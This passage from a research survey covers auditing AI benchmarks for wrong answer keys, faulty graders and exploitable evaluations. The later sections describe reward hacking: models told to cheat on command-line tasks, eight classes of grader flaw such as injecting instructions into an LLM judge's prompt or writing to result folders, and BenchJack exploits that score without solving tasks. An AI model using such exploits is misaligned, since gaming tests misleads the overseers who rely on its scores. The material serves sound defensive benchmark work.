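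Some of the flaws were wrong answer keys. One GSM8K question asks how much four girls raised for a carnival, and its key is $2,280 because the worked solution adds $400 for a girl who raised $300. Others were grading faults, such as rejecting "$5.00" when the key was "$5". Nobody could find these grading faults by reading only the question and key.

Truong and colleagues then tested a language model as a first reviewer. They gave OpenAI's o1 a question, its key and several models' graded answers. They asked it to solve the problem, look for a second reading, and check whether the grader had rejected any answer that meant the same as the key. This last check let it catch grading faults, which the rubric judges in the previous section could not do. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, nearly all because of grading. The paper reports 98% precision, but with about 30 invalid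 questions, a single false finding would bring precision below 97%. The 98% may be an average over several runs or the share of all 100 verdicts that were right.

An expert can check o1's short explanation faster than they can solve the problem and read a dozen answers, so the first pass should save work, though the researchers did not measure how much. GSM8K is a favorable case because o1 could solve nearly all of it, and a reviewer is much less useful for checking a question's answer key when it can't solve the question.

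Revising GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from near the bottom of the ranking to second place, which exposes a weakness in the method. The auditor needs to know which models are strong, but the scores that rank them include the flawed items. If a benchmark has many errors of the same kind, a capable model can look weak, and its disagreement with the answer keys then counts for less than it should.

### Items that strong models cannot pass

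Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, reduced this problem by estimating the models' ability from the better-behaved items first. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions. The other four are preference benchmarks, which developers use to test reward models (models that score other models' output during training). Each item in a preference benchmark contains a request and two or more responses, and the key records which response is best.

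After dropping items with tied or unanimous answers, Land and Bikel had 19,164 left. They estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 whose results rose clearly with the models' scores on related items. Then they kept those abilities fixed and fitted a curve to every item separately, using a four-parameter form:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The new parameters are a floor, c, the success rate of the weakest models, and a ceiling, d, the success rate an extremely strong model would reach. On a sound item, the ceiling should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the item if the curve with the ceiling at 0 matched the results better. In that case, the models' answers move away from the answer key as ability increases.

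This test flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 then labeled items as correct, mislabeled or subjective after reading other models' arguments for and against the answer key. It judged 81% of the flagged items mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Precision was higher for the strongest flags, with 95% of the top 200 mislabeled when subjective items are left out. But 3% of more than 18,000 unflagged items is over 500, so the test misses many flawed items.

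Simply ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models contradicted the answer key came close, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. Counting the disagreements of all 114 models equally gave only 73.5%, and ranking by low discrimination (a) in the plain two-parameter model gave 72.5%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using the strongest models' answers, and the curve fitting adds a little more.

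These figures depend on labels from GPT-5.4, which was one of the 114 models. Removing it from the panel left precision in the top 100 at 98%, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.4 labeling flags that its own answers helped produce. But GPT-5.4 may still share mistakes with the other strong models. Land and Bikel read the most strongly flagged items and found that GPT-5.4 was usually right about the failures, though it sometimes labeled a key correct when the choice was a matter of taste.

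Their reading turned up three main sources of error:

- **Mechanical rules for choosing the key.** RM-Bench pairs a very short version of a good response with a long, well-formatted version of a flawed one, to test whether reward models prefer style to substance. Sometimes the short version is too short to be any use. In one item, the user requests a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The "better" response only restates the request in a sentence, and the "worse" one contains a working program. The test flagged 32% of the items in the hardest chat category.
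- **Errors copied from older benchmarks.** One question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels before hitting the ground. The original answer was 209.1 meters. When the question became a ten-choice item in MMLU-Pro, the key changed to 198.7, and JudgeBench later copied the wrong key.
- **Questions without a single best answer.** In a multiple-choice version of the MATH benchmark, two of the choices for one item are the same point, (4, π), and differ only by a space in the source code.

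The last group appeared mostly among the weaker flags, which explains much of the fall in precision further down the list.

### Sound items that look broken

Strong models can also fail an item because it is well designed. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions whose wrong choices are meant to tempt people with partial knowledge of the subject. A weak model guesses and is sometimes right, while a stronger one follows a plausible argument to the wrong choice. A wrong answer key can produce the same pattern, so the models' results alone can't show whether the item is flawed. Land and Bikel's test flagged six of GPQA Diamond's 165 questions. They counted all six as false positives because they had decided in advance to trust the answer keys, which only specialists could check.

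An item may also measure a different skill from the rest of its benchmark. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models and found that a single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models. HarmBench rewards a model for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. If an auditor pooled the two and most items came from HarmBench, sound items from OR-Bench-Hard would have negative slopes and look mislabeled.

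Models can also differ in ways that are less obvious or unrelated to skill. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared two versions of Mistral 7B whose total scores differed by only 17 out of 5,761 items. On one task, the first did about 30 percentage points better when the right answer was A, and the second did about 35 points better when it was C. An item's results can therefore look odd because of its answer letter. An auditor can check for this by seeing whether the flagged items share an answer letter.

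Which items get flagged also depends on which models are used. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran six models 20 times on each item and flagged items where stronger models succeeded less often, by more than chance would explain. On GSM8K, they flagged 3.8% of items when all six models came from the Qwen2.5 family and 28.1% when the models came from several families. The questions were the same, so most of the extra flags probably reflect differences between the families. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) likewise treats discrimination as dependent on both the item and the population of models. On SWE-bench Verified, tasks on which the top ten agents all had the same result still had high discrimination across the 134 agents in the study, because they separated older agents from newer ones.

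### Errors that every model shares

Like re-answering, this method misses any error that all the models share with the key, such as a common misconception or a memorized wrong answer. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 items because all the generative models had given the same answer, which in most cases matched the key. Their method could not detect a wrong key in these items.

Memorization can also hide an error when only some models were trained on the key. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the keys of flagged preference items 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have trained on the benchmark's data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such tests. If a panel included several strong models like it, their agreement would make wrong keys look right.

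When every model's answer differs from the key, the item at least attracts attention. Land and Bikel found 27 such items, read them all, and judged 22 mislabeled and the other five subjective. The problem in one of them is to give the value of 1 + 2/(3 + 4/5) as a fraction. In all four versions of that item, the response marked as better miscopies the expression at the start.

For agent tasks, failure by every model is much weaker evidence of a defect. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined 125 tasks from the development of Terminal-Bench 3 that no agent had passed honestly. In 78, the reference solution passed and the researchers found no other disqualifying fault. Of the rest, 14 had a reference solution that failed, eight suffered mainly from infrastructure failures, and four could be passed only through an exploit. For the remaining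 21, there was too little evidence that anyone could solve them. Even the 78 may be flawed, because the grader may accept the reference solution but reject other valid ones.

### Using a panel before release

The method suits benchmarks that are already in use, since their maintainers can reuse other people's results. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. A new benchmark has no results yet, but its developer can run existing models on it before release. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), a system for building robotics benchmarks, fits the two-parameter model to results from 11 models. It flags items with a reversed slope for a review of their answer, scoring and wording, but does not change how much they count toward the benchmark score. It also repeats the analysis on random resamples of the 11 models to check which findings depend on only a few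 models.

Land and Bikel measured what a smaller panel costs. They removed models while keeping the same range of ability, and recalculated precision among the top 100 items:

| Models in the panel | Precision in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

Results on a new benchmark would probably be worse than this table suggests. Land and Bikel picked their 100 items from about 19,000, and a benchmark of 500 items will contain far fewer clear errors to put at the top of the list. Estimates from small panels of models are also unstable. On one benchmark, when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. A statistical penalty for extreme values raised this to 68%.

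A developer with about 15 models could avoid much of this uncertainty by ranking them on an established benchmark of the same skill, provided its keys are reliable, instead of estimating their ability from the new items. The developer then lists the new items on which the best models contradict the key, starting with those that weaker models pass, and adds every item that all the models fail. With so few models, this list should work about as well as a fitted curve. In Land and Bikel's smallest panel, ranking items by disagreement had 75% precision and the curve had 71%. The models should come from several organizations, since models from one developer often share training data and mistakes.

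As with re-answering, experts then have to read the flagged items, because some will be sound. Here, the sound ones will mainly be good trap questions and questions about less common skills. It is also worth checking a small random sample of the items that every model passes, because any error the models all share with the answer key would be among them.

Running many models on agent tasks quickly becomes expensive. The roughly 26,000 agent attempts in the Terminal-Bench 3 record cost $105,933, or about $4 each. At that price, running 15 models once on each of 500 tasks would cost about $30,000, and one attempt is weak evidence about a task that an agent passes only some of the time. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) offers a way to predict a task's difficulty before any agent has tried it, but difficulty is not evidence of a defect. Running the reference solution and an empty solution costs far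 less than running a panel of agents, and can show directly that a task is broken.

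## How does an agent audit a task that has to be executed?

Running the reference solution and an empty solution catches a grader that fails the reference solution or passes the empty one. Some broken tasks pass both checks because neither check involves the instruction. In one ScienceAgentBench task, the instruction names one data file (`ecg_1000hz.csv`), but the reference solution reads another (`bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`). The grader compares an agent's output with the reference solution's output, so the reference solution passes, an empty solution fails, and an agent that follows the instruction also fails.

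The Foscarnet task is unfair in the same way. An agent can choose the right drug, write it in SMILES notation as the instruction requires, and get no credit because the grader checks for the drug's name.

An auditor finds defects by cross-checking the instruction, reference solution, grader and environment for places where any two disagree. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a conflict between environment and grader in MedAgentBench, where agents work with medical records. When an agent submits a change, the environment returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code changes the record. The grader uses that message as its evidence. The maintainers had documented the missing step, but nothing the agent reads mentions it.

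### One prompt for the whole task

BenchGuard, the tool that Tu and colleagues built, does its cross-checking in a single call to a language model. The prompt contains the instruction, the code of the reference solution and the grader with line numbers, and a description of the data and environment. It takes the model through six phases:

1. Read the instruction and work out what output it requires.
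2. Trace the reference solution line by line, and compare its data, method and output format with the instruction.
3. Trace the grader, and check that it measures what the instruction requests and accepts every valid form of the answer.
4. Look for details missing from the instruction, and keep only those that an agent could not discover for itself.
5. Look for missing software, wrong file paths, and resources that the environment does not provide.
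6. Merge duplicate findings, separate findings that combine several defects, and write the report.

The fourth phase prevents many pointless complaints. For example, the instruction need not give a column's name if an agent can learn it by opening the file. But an agent can't discover everything this way. One task in BIXBench, a set of 205 bioinformatics tasks, compares gene activity in diseased and healthy samples, and its reference solution also adjusts for sex. An agent can see that the data include sex, but it has no way to know that the expected answer depends on adjusting for it.

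For the last phase, the prompt includes two rules for counting defects. Two findings are the same defect if one repair would fix both. If someone could repair one part of a finding and leave the other part broken, the two parts are separate defects. Without such rules, an auditor can inflate its count by describing one mistake in several ways.

BenchGuard sorts defects by whether the fault lies in the reference solution, the grader, the instruction or the environment. When a fault could lie in either the instruction or the reference solution, the model has to assign it to the instruction. Tu and colleagues chose this rule because reference solutions usually come from working code, while instructions often leave out the assumptions behind that code.

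Each finding also has a severity, a suggested repair, and a confidence between 0 and 1. BenchGuard labels a finding "confirmed" at a confidence of 0.8 or higher, "likely" from 0.55 and "possible" from 0.3, and drops anything lower. "Confirmed" is misleading, since the label reflects only the model's own confidence. Tu and colleagues warn that the confidence scores are not calibrated, so findings with a score of 0.8 may not be right 80% of the time.

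In *AgentSuite*, Suh, Ji and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to benchmarks for agents that use tools. Their auditor, COBA, compares the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. Like BenchGuard, it combines fixed rules with a model's review. They report that COBA's verdicts closely match those of expert reviewers.

### Twelve defects and twenty-four revisions

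BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors confirmed, although nine subject experts had helped review the tasks before release. They include both mismatches above, a requirement that no agent could meet, and a reference solution that computed the wrong correlation measure.

Tu and colleagues then measured how many of the 12 each model found, counting only findings that named the exact cause. Claude Opus 4.6 found 10, and the other four models found 7 each. Together, the five models found 11. When the prompt also included a program that an agent had written for the task, Opus found 11 and the five models together found all 12.

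These figures show how much one model misses that another finds. They are not recall in the usual sense, because the list contains only defects that BenchGuard itself found, so a defect it never found could not lower the score.

BIXBench allows a fairer test because domain experts, working independently of BenchGuard, had re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 issues and compared BenchGuard's findings with them. They counted a match as exact if BenchGuard identified the same cause, and partial if it identified only the right area.

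| Auditor | Findings in 50 tasks | Exact matches, of 24 | Exact or partial, of 24 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 114 | 11 | 23 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 9 | 14 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 102 | 12 | 21 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 | 13 | 19 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 8 | 14 | $3.64 |
| All five pooled | 383 | 20 | 23 | $14.38 |

The best single model had an exact recall of 54.2%, and the pool reached 83.3%. A language model judged which findings matched. When two other models judged instead, the pool's exact matches fell from 20 to 19 with one and 17 with the other, while the number with at least a partial match stayed at 23 or 24. The team also checked all 20 exact matches by hand and found no mistakes.

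Of the 24 issues, 21 were details missing from the instruction and the other three were errors in the reference solution or answer. None was a fault in the grader or the environment, so this test provides little evidence of how well BenchGuard finds such faults.

The computing cost is trivial, but someone has to read the 383 findings. Only 111 of them matched an expert revision even partly. The team sorted the other 272, which took less than an hour:

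| What the unmatched findings were | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints about scoring that showed no actual harm to a score | 112 |
| Objections to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Requests for information that the environment already supplied | 44 |
| Sensible clarifications that would not affect a score | 44 |
| Concrete contradictions that could change the answer | 24 |

The 24 contradictions came from only five tasks because several models reported the same ones. In one task, the grader removes a minus sign before comparing numbers. In another, the reference solution silently discards two samples. All five models noticed this, but the expert reviewers had not marked it. Nobody has confirmed that these five tasks are defective, but they show why an unmatched finding is not necessarily false.

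Reporting only the issues that several models agree on would shorten the list but miss many defects. Two or more models exactly matched 15 of the 24 issues, and three or more matched only 11. Much of the pool's advantage comes from defects that only one model noticed.

### An auditor that opens the files

A task with a large code repository does not fit neatly into one prompt, so Auto Benchmark Audit (Wang et al.) gives an agent the files and lets it decide where to look.

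A separate agent, the evidence collector, starts from the benchmark's name and web address and downloads its code and data. It then writes and runs a program that produces a record for every task, with the instruction, the expected answer, and the locations of the reference solution, environment and grader. The collector adds notes on where the relevant scoring code is and what it does. This step let the team use one auditor on very different benchmarks, but it can also introduce errors. If the collector points to the wrong scoring code, the auditor will criticize a grader that the benchmark doesn't use.

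The auditor was Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, a program that lets the model read files and execute commands. It began a new session for each task and had to open every listed file before making a claim about it. An audit cost about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

For each finding, the auditor reports whether the problem lies in the instruction, the environment or the evaluation, which includes the grader and the answer key. It also cites the files that support the claim, explains the consequences, and suggests a repair. It rates severity by imagining five competent developers who receive only the instruction:

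- A rating of 0 means that the instruction is sufficient and the tests are fair. A very hard task gets a 0 if its requirements are clear.
- A rating of 1, a minor issue, means that a competent developer could work out what the tests require, but only with deliberate effort. Some would choose another reasonable reading and fail.
- A rating of 2, a major issue, means that expertise cannot make up for what the instruction omits or misstates, or that the tests are too narrow, too broad or aimed at something else.

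Imagining the five developers helps the auditor find false rejections, since it can ask whether their sound work would fail. It helps less with false acceptances. If a weak test accepts almost anything, all five developers pass and the thought experiment doesn't reveal the flaw. The written scale covers tests that are too broad, but the auditor has to notice them in some other way.

The auditor can examine a task's files alone or together with records of an agent's run. The records include what the agent did, the output of the tests, and the agent's final work. They can reveal that a download no longer works or that the tests rejected a reasonable solution.

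### A quarter of the tasks, but not a quarter proven broken

Wang and colleagues ran the audit without run records on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including ordinary question-and-answer items as well as tasks for agents. The auditor reported at least one major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Share with a major finding |
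|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and other media | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |

Mathematics benchmarks usually have short answers and simple graders, and about 65% of their major issues were in the instruction. Safety benchmarks more often use a language model or a rubric to judge responses, and about half of their issues were in the evaluation.

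All of these percentages reflect what the auditor reported. People checked only a small sample of its 14,024 major findings, so the table does not show that 42.2% of safety tasks are defective. The rate also varies widely among the safety benchmarks. The auditor reported major issues in 115 of 116 tasks from PrefCleanBench but only 12 of 150 from DeceptionBench, and seven of the 22 safety benchmarks account for about three-quarters of the flagged tasks. When an auditor flags nearly every task in a benchmark, the tasks may share one real flaw, or the auditor may have misunderstood how the benchmark works. In either case, the findings are closer to one claim than to 115 separate ones, so a reviewer should check that shared claim first.

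The percentages can also be too low. In SWE-Bench Pro, the auditor found major issues in 85 of 731 tasks (11.6%). OpenAI examined the same tasks with more evidence. An automatic filter first checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Agents with access to each task's code and environment then ran tests and investigated the failures, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4%). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the automatic analysis. Their reviews identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

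Part of the gap comes from the teams' different severity thresholds. Wang and colleagues' auditor reported minor issues in another 142 tasks, and including those brings its total to 227, or 31%. Readers therefore need to know the severity threshold to interpret a prevalence figure.

### How the findings held up

The strongest test of Auto Benchmark Audit used repairs that other people had made independently. Terminal-Bench 2 is a set of 89 command-line tasks that had each received an average of three hours of human review, according to *Every benchmark is broken*. Its maintainers later proposed repairs to 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues excluded four tasks whose repairs only adjusted resources or the reference solution, and divided the rest into 21 issues. Using run records, their auditor identified the exact cause of 14 issues and came close on three more.

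One of the 14 involved a task that requires a single program valid in both C and Python. The test required the folder to contain only the source file, but the instruction omitted this condition. One of the four it missed was a task on repairing a git repository, where leftover installation files allowed agents to cheat.

The maintainers' list also provides a rough check on precision. On the tasks they repaired, 14 of the auditor's 24 findings (58.3%) matched a repair exactly. This is a lower bound, since the other findings may describe real defects that the maintainers had not fixed. The auditor also flagged 11 tasks outside the proposal. The team manually reviewed the seven with major issues and fully agreed with 8 of the auditor's 11 findings on them.

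| Test of Auto Benchmark Audit | Measure | Exact | Exact or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' repairs to Terminal-Bench 2, with run records | Recall | 14 of 21 (66.7%) | 17 of 21 (81.0%) |
| Expert revisions to BIXBench | Recall | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 19 of 24 (79.2%) |
| BenchGuard's defects in ScienceAgentBench | Share recovered | 10 of 12 (83.3%) | 11 of 12 (91.7%) |
| 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks, without run records | Precision | 73% | 91% |
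| 30 minor findings from the same benchmarks | Precision | 63% | 83% |
| 25 major findings from SWE-bench Verified, with run records | Precision | 92% | 96% |

On BIXBench, the auditor exactly matched two more issues than BenchGuard with the same model, Opus 4.6. The two tied on ScienceAgentBench, where the comparison again used a list BenchGuard produced. The auditor also flagged pylint-4551 as a major issue without looking up the project's history or searching the web.

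The precision figures come from small samples. With 56 findings and a result of 73%, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 60% to 83%. For the 25 findings from SWE-bench Verified, the range is roughly 75% to 98%. The higher result on SWE-bench Verified doesn't prove that run records improve precision, because the two samples also come from different sets of benchmarks.

The 73% can't be assumed to hold for the whole survey, because the sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks, none of them in medicine or safety, the two domains with the highest shares of flagged tasks. Multiplying 25.7% by 73% gives an estimate of about 19% of tasks with a major issue that would be confirmed on review, but this assumes equal precision everywhere and ignores the defects that the auditor missed.

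The difference between exact and partial matches matters most to the maintainer who has to repair the task, because a finding in the right area but with the wrong cause may lead them to change the wrong thing. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tested auditors on defects that benchmark authors had acknowledged in later versions. GPT-5.4 identified the right cause of 35% to 60% of them. Counting a defect as found whenever the auditor flagged the task at all overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points, because an auditor can flag a broken task for a reason unrelated to the actual defect.

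### What an agent's attempt adds

Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks with and without run records. With records, the share of tasks with a major finding rose by an average of 8.5 percentage points, while the share with only minor findings fell by 2.4 points. On average, the audit without records gave a major rating to only 53% of the tasks that the audit with records rated major.

The two audits disagree partly because an auditor can learn from a run record, but not from the task's files, that a website has changed or that one agent's leftovers have contaminated another run. The audit without records more often noticed ambiguous descriptions and leaked tests. Some of the remaining disagreement may be ordinary variation between two runs of the same auditor. A developer who can run both audits should combine their findings, since each finds flaws the other misses.

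Giving an auditor more evidence can help or hurt. In Tu and colleagues' tests, adding an agent's complete program improved or preserved every model's exact-match score on ScienceAgentBench. On BIXBench, where they added only a short summary of the agent's work, Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 11 exact matches to 16, but Opus 4.6 fell from 13 to 8. The five models' pooled results gained only one exact match. A summary may leave out the step that exposed the defect while drawing the auditor's attention to the agent's account of the task.

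Run records may also bias the auditor. If it can see that an agent failed, it may look harder for flaws in the task. Its findings would then partly reflect the scores it was supposed to check, and deleting the flagged tasks would raise scores whether or not those tasks were flawed.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the auditor was merely flagging failures by dividing tasks into four groups, according to whether the agent passed and whether the auditor reported an issue at its highest severity rating. If it was, the additional flags from run records should fall almost entirely on failed tasks, but on most of the benchmarks, the auditor with run records flagged about as many passed tasks as the auditor without them, or more.

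That result rules out the extreme version of the objection, but a failure could still make a flag more likely. The overall association between failure and flags can't show whether it does, because real defects also make agents fail. A stronger test would give the auditor a successful and a failed record of the same task in separate sessions. The task's defects would be the same in both, so a consistent difference in the number of false findings would reveal the bias.

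An auditor that attempts the task itself can wrongly attribute a failure to its own code when the benchmark is at fault. In *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, GPT-5.4 tended to make this mistake when it had access to the software that runs the tests. Gemini was less prone to it, and the choice of model mattered more than the design of the audit.

### Higher scores in nearly the same order

Wang and colleagues recalculated public scores after removing every task with a major or minor finding from the audit that used run records. Average scores rose by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. The largest average rise was about 12.8 points, on DABstep, a data-analysis benchmark.

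A rise in an agent's score after flagged tasks are removed doesn't alone show that those tasks were defective. Suppose an agent passes 75 of 100 tasks, and an auditor removes 20 tasks, 15 of which the agent had failed. Its score rises from 75% to 87.5% (70 of 80). The score would rise just as much if those 20 tasks were sound but difficult. To tell whether the tasks were defective or just difficult, the auditor would have to compare them with unflagged tasks of similar difficulty, or repair them and run the agent again.

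The changes in ranking also need careful interpretation. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places after the removal, while one lower system rose eight places and another fell eight. But the systems in fourth to fifteenth place were then less than one percentage point apart, a difference of at most four tasks, so almost any change to the set of tasks would reorder them. Removing only the tasks with major findings raised scores by about five points and moved most systems by no more than two places.

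Removing all flagged tasks had larger effects on Terminal-Bench 2, where one system rose from seventh place to second and another fell from fifth to twelfth. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so each removal affects the result much more.

Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired Terminal-Bench 2 instead of deleting tasks from it. Their audit combined automatic tests with a model's judgment and found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Across 19 agents, scores on the repaired version rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions (1 would mean an identical order). Repair gives better evidence of the defects' effect than deletion does, because agents could gain only by passing the repaired tasks. The results suggest that the defects had lowered most agents' scores without greatly favoring any of them.

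Corrections can also lower a score. When the ScienceAgentBench team repaired tasks that BenchGuard had flagged, most of the results Tu and colleagues list rose by 0.3 to 2 points. But one model's result on a separate measure fell by 1.9 points because the old version had scored the model too high.

### Making the auditor reproduce the answer

A finding is more convincing if the auditor has to demonstrate it. Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) designed an audit around this idea in *ELT-Bench-Verified*. ELT-Bench contains 100 tasks in which an agent copies data from several sources into a database and transforms it into new tables. The grader compares each column of those tables with recorded values. Their agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, had produced 660 columns that did not match.

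For each of these columns, a second agent running Claude Opus 4.5 tried to work out how the recorded values were produced. It wrote a database query, ran it on the source data, compared the result with the recorded column, and revised the query to try to match every row. It succeeded for 630 columns. Comparing each successful query with the original agent's query showed where the two differed. In one column, described as "The GNP growth rate of the country," the original agent had written 0.0441 for Aruba, while the benchmark recorded 4.41. The agent's calculation was right, but it gave a fraction where the benchmark used a percentage.

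A matching query proves that the auditor has found one way to produce the recorded values. It does not prove that a reader of the instruction would have chosen that way, and an agent that keeps revising can arrive at a query that nobody would reasonably expect. A data engineer therefore read all the reports and decided who was at fault:

| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake | 442 | 67.0% |
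| The grader rejected an equivalent answer | 156 | 23.6% |
| The description was ambiguous | 32 | 4.8% |
| The recorded values were wrong | 30 | 4.5% |

The benchmark was responsible for 33.0% of the mismatches. Three other people classified a sample of 50 columns and largely agreed on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault (kappa of 0.85). But they worked only from the auditor's reports, so an error in a report could have misled all three.

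No reasonable query reproduced the values in the remaining 30 columns. One column should mark posts by "the most influential user", but the recorded values fit only users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th. The auditor proposed corrected values for all 30 columns. Three engineers who had seen neither the old values nor the proposals then wrote their own queries. On average, two engineers agreed with each other on 57.8% of the columns, and they agreed with the auditor on only 36.7%. The auditor showed that the recorded values were wrong, but neither it nor the engineers could establish the right ones. Zanoli and colleagues removed the 30 columns.

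They kept the ambiguous descriptions because they thought agents should be able to handle unclear requests. They also changed the grader to accept equivalent formats. In a blind check of 20 columns that only the new grader accepted, engineers agreed with it every time. With the same agent and model, the number of tables that passed rose from 46 to 66 of 203 (22.66% to 32.51%). Changing the grader alone raised the number to 61.

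The audit began with rejected columns, so it was a search for false rejections. The engineers also checked 15 of the 1,572 columns that both graders accepted and found them all correct, but a sample of 15 could easily miss a false acceptance rate of 10%. OpenAI's investigating agents had a similar weakness. They named weak tests as the main fault in 4.1% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, while the engineers did so in 9.4%. False acceptances are harder to find because they look like successes until someone deliberately tries to pass without doing the work, whereas a failed attempt gives an auditor an error message to investigate.

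## How does a model search for ways to score without doing the task?

An auditor can find false acceptances by trying to cause them. It looks for the easiest way to get a high score, whether or not that involves doing the task. If it gets full marks without doing any of the work, the grader is flawed, and anyone can rerun the demonstration to confirm it. By contrast, when an auditor checks a task for correctness and reports that a test is too narrow, someone has to judge whether the report is right.

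The proof holds only if the agent did none of the work. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks without showing them the grader's code. The models passed the grader 4,848 times, but a judge model classified only 75% of those passes as cheating. In the rest, the models had solved the task despite their instructions. Cheating worked at least once on 409 tasks (22%), and the team found no mistakes when it checked the first 49 of these by hand.

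*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an auditing tool that mostly avoids this problem by running a script in place of the model. The script cannot reason about a task, so any points it scores come from a flaw.

### Eight kinds of flaw

The team started from published cases of reward hacking and sorted their causes into eight classes. The examples below describe the benchmarks before any repair.

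| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change what the grader uses | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the environment that holds the agent's patch |
| Leaked answers | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena publishes 5,000 questions together with their answers |
| Code execution | The grader runs part of the agent's output as code | AgentBench's database tasks can treat an answer as a program |
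| Judge manipulation | An answer can contain instructions to the model that judges it | WebArena inserts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts text that merely contains the right answer | On WebArena, a long list of numbers can match a question whose answer is one number |
| Gaps in scoring logic | Some path through the scoring code skips a check | MLE-bench records a crash in the grader as a missing score instead of a failure |
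| Untrusted results | The grader reads a result that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE takes the score from a folder that the agent can write to |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require | AgentBench gives a database task control over other environments on the same machine |

Several small flaws can combine into a serious one. For example, unrestricted internet access does little harm by itself, but if the answers are online, a model can look them up instead of doing the task.

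The team also turned the classes into a checklist of 30 items for benchmark developers. The items cover isolation (six), handling of the agent's output (four), judge models (five), answer matching (five), scoring logic (three), and permissions (five). The other two are for developers to attack their own benchmark before release. Most items are simple to state. For example, the grader should run outside the agent's environment, crashed tasks should still count in the total, and an agent that submits nothing should score zero on every task. But a person has to go through the list again for each new benchmark and revision, so the team automated the work.

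### From a map of the grader to a demonstration

BenchJack directs a coding agent through three main stages. In the first, the coding agent downloads the benchmark and maps how it produces a score. It lists every task and finds the official evaluation command, the scoring code, the tested agent's environment, and every point where the tested agent's output reaches the grader.

In the second stage, the auditor marks each of the eight classes as present, absent or uncertain and cites the supporting file and line. For each flaw, it records the severity and the affected tasks. Conventional code scanners speed this up because they can find every place where a grader executes text as code. They help much less with judge manipulation and gaps in scoring logic, because the auditor has to understand what the code is meant to do.

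In the third stage, the auditor writes a program that runs the benchmark and scores as highly as possible without solving any tasks. The program must start the evaluation in the official way, without first changing the benchmark's files. It must use the benchmark's own agent software, if it has any, and only the information and actions that a model would have during a test. These rules exclude trivial tricks, such as editing the grader before the evaluation starts. The auditor then checks the program against the rules and records only the tasks on which the program succeeded.

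### Ten benchmarks, ten exploits

Running on Claude Code, BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks the team chose. The exploits succeeded on every task in six benchmarks and on about 90% or more of the tasks in three others. On AgentBench, the exploit succeeded on 300 of 903 tasks because the flaw affected only the database tasks.

The WebArena result somewhat overstates what a real model could score this way, because the script that stood in for the tested model also received the requests meant for the judge and answered them in its own favor. A real model could do this only if it were also the judge.

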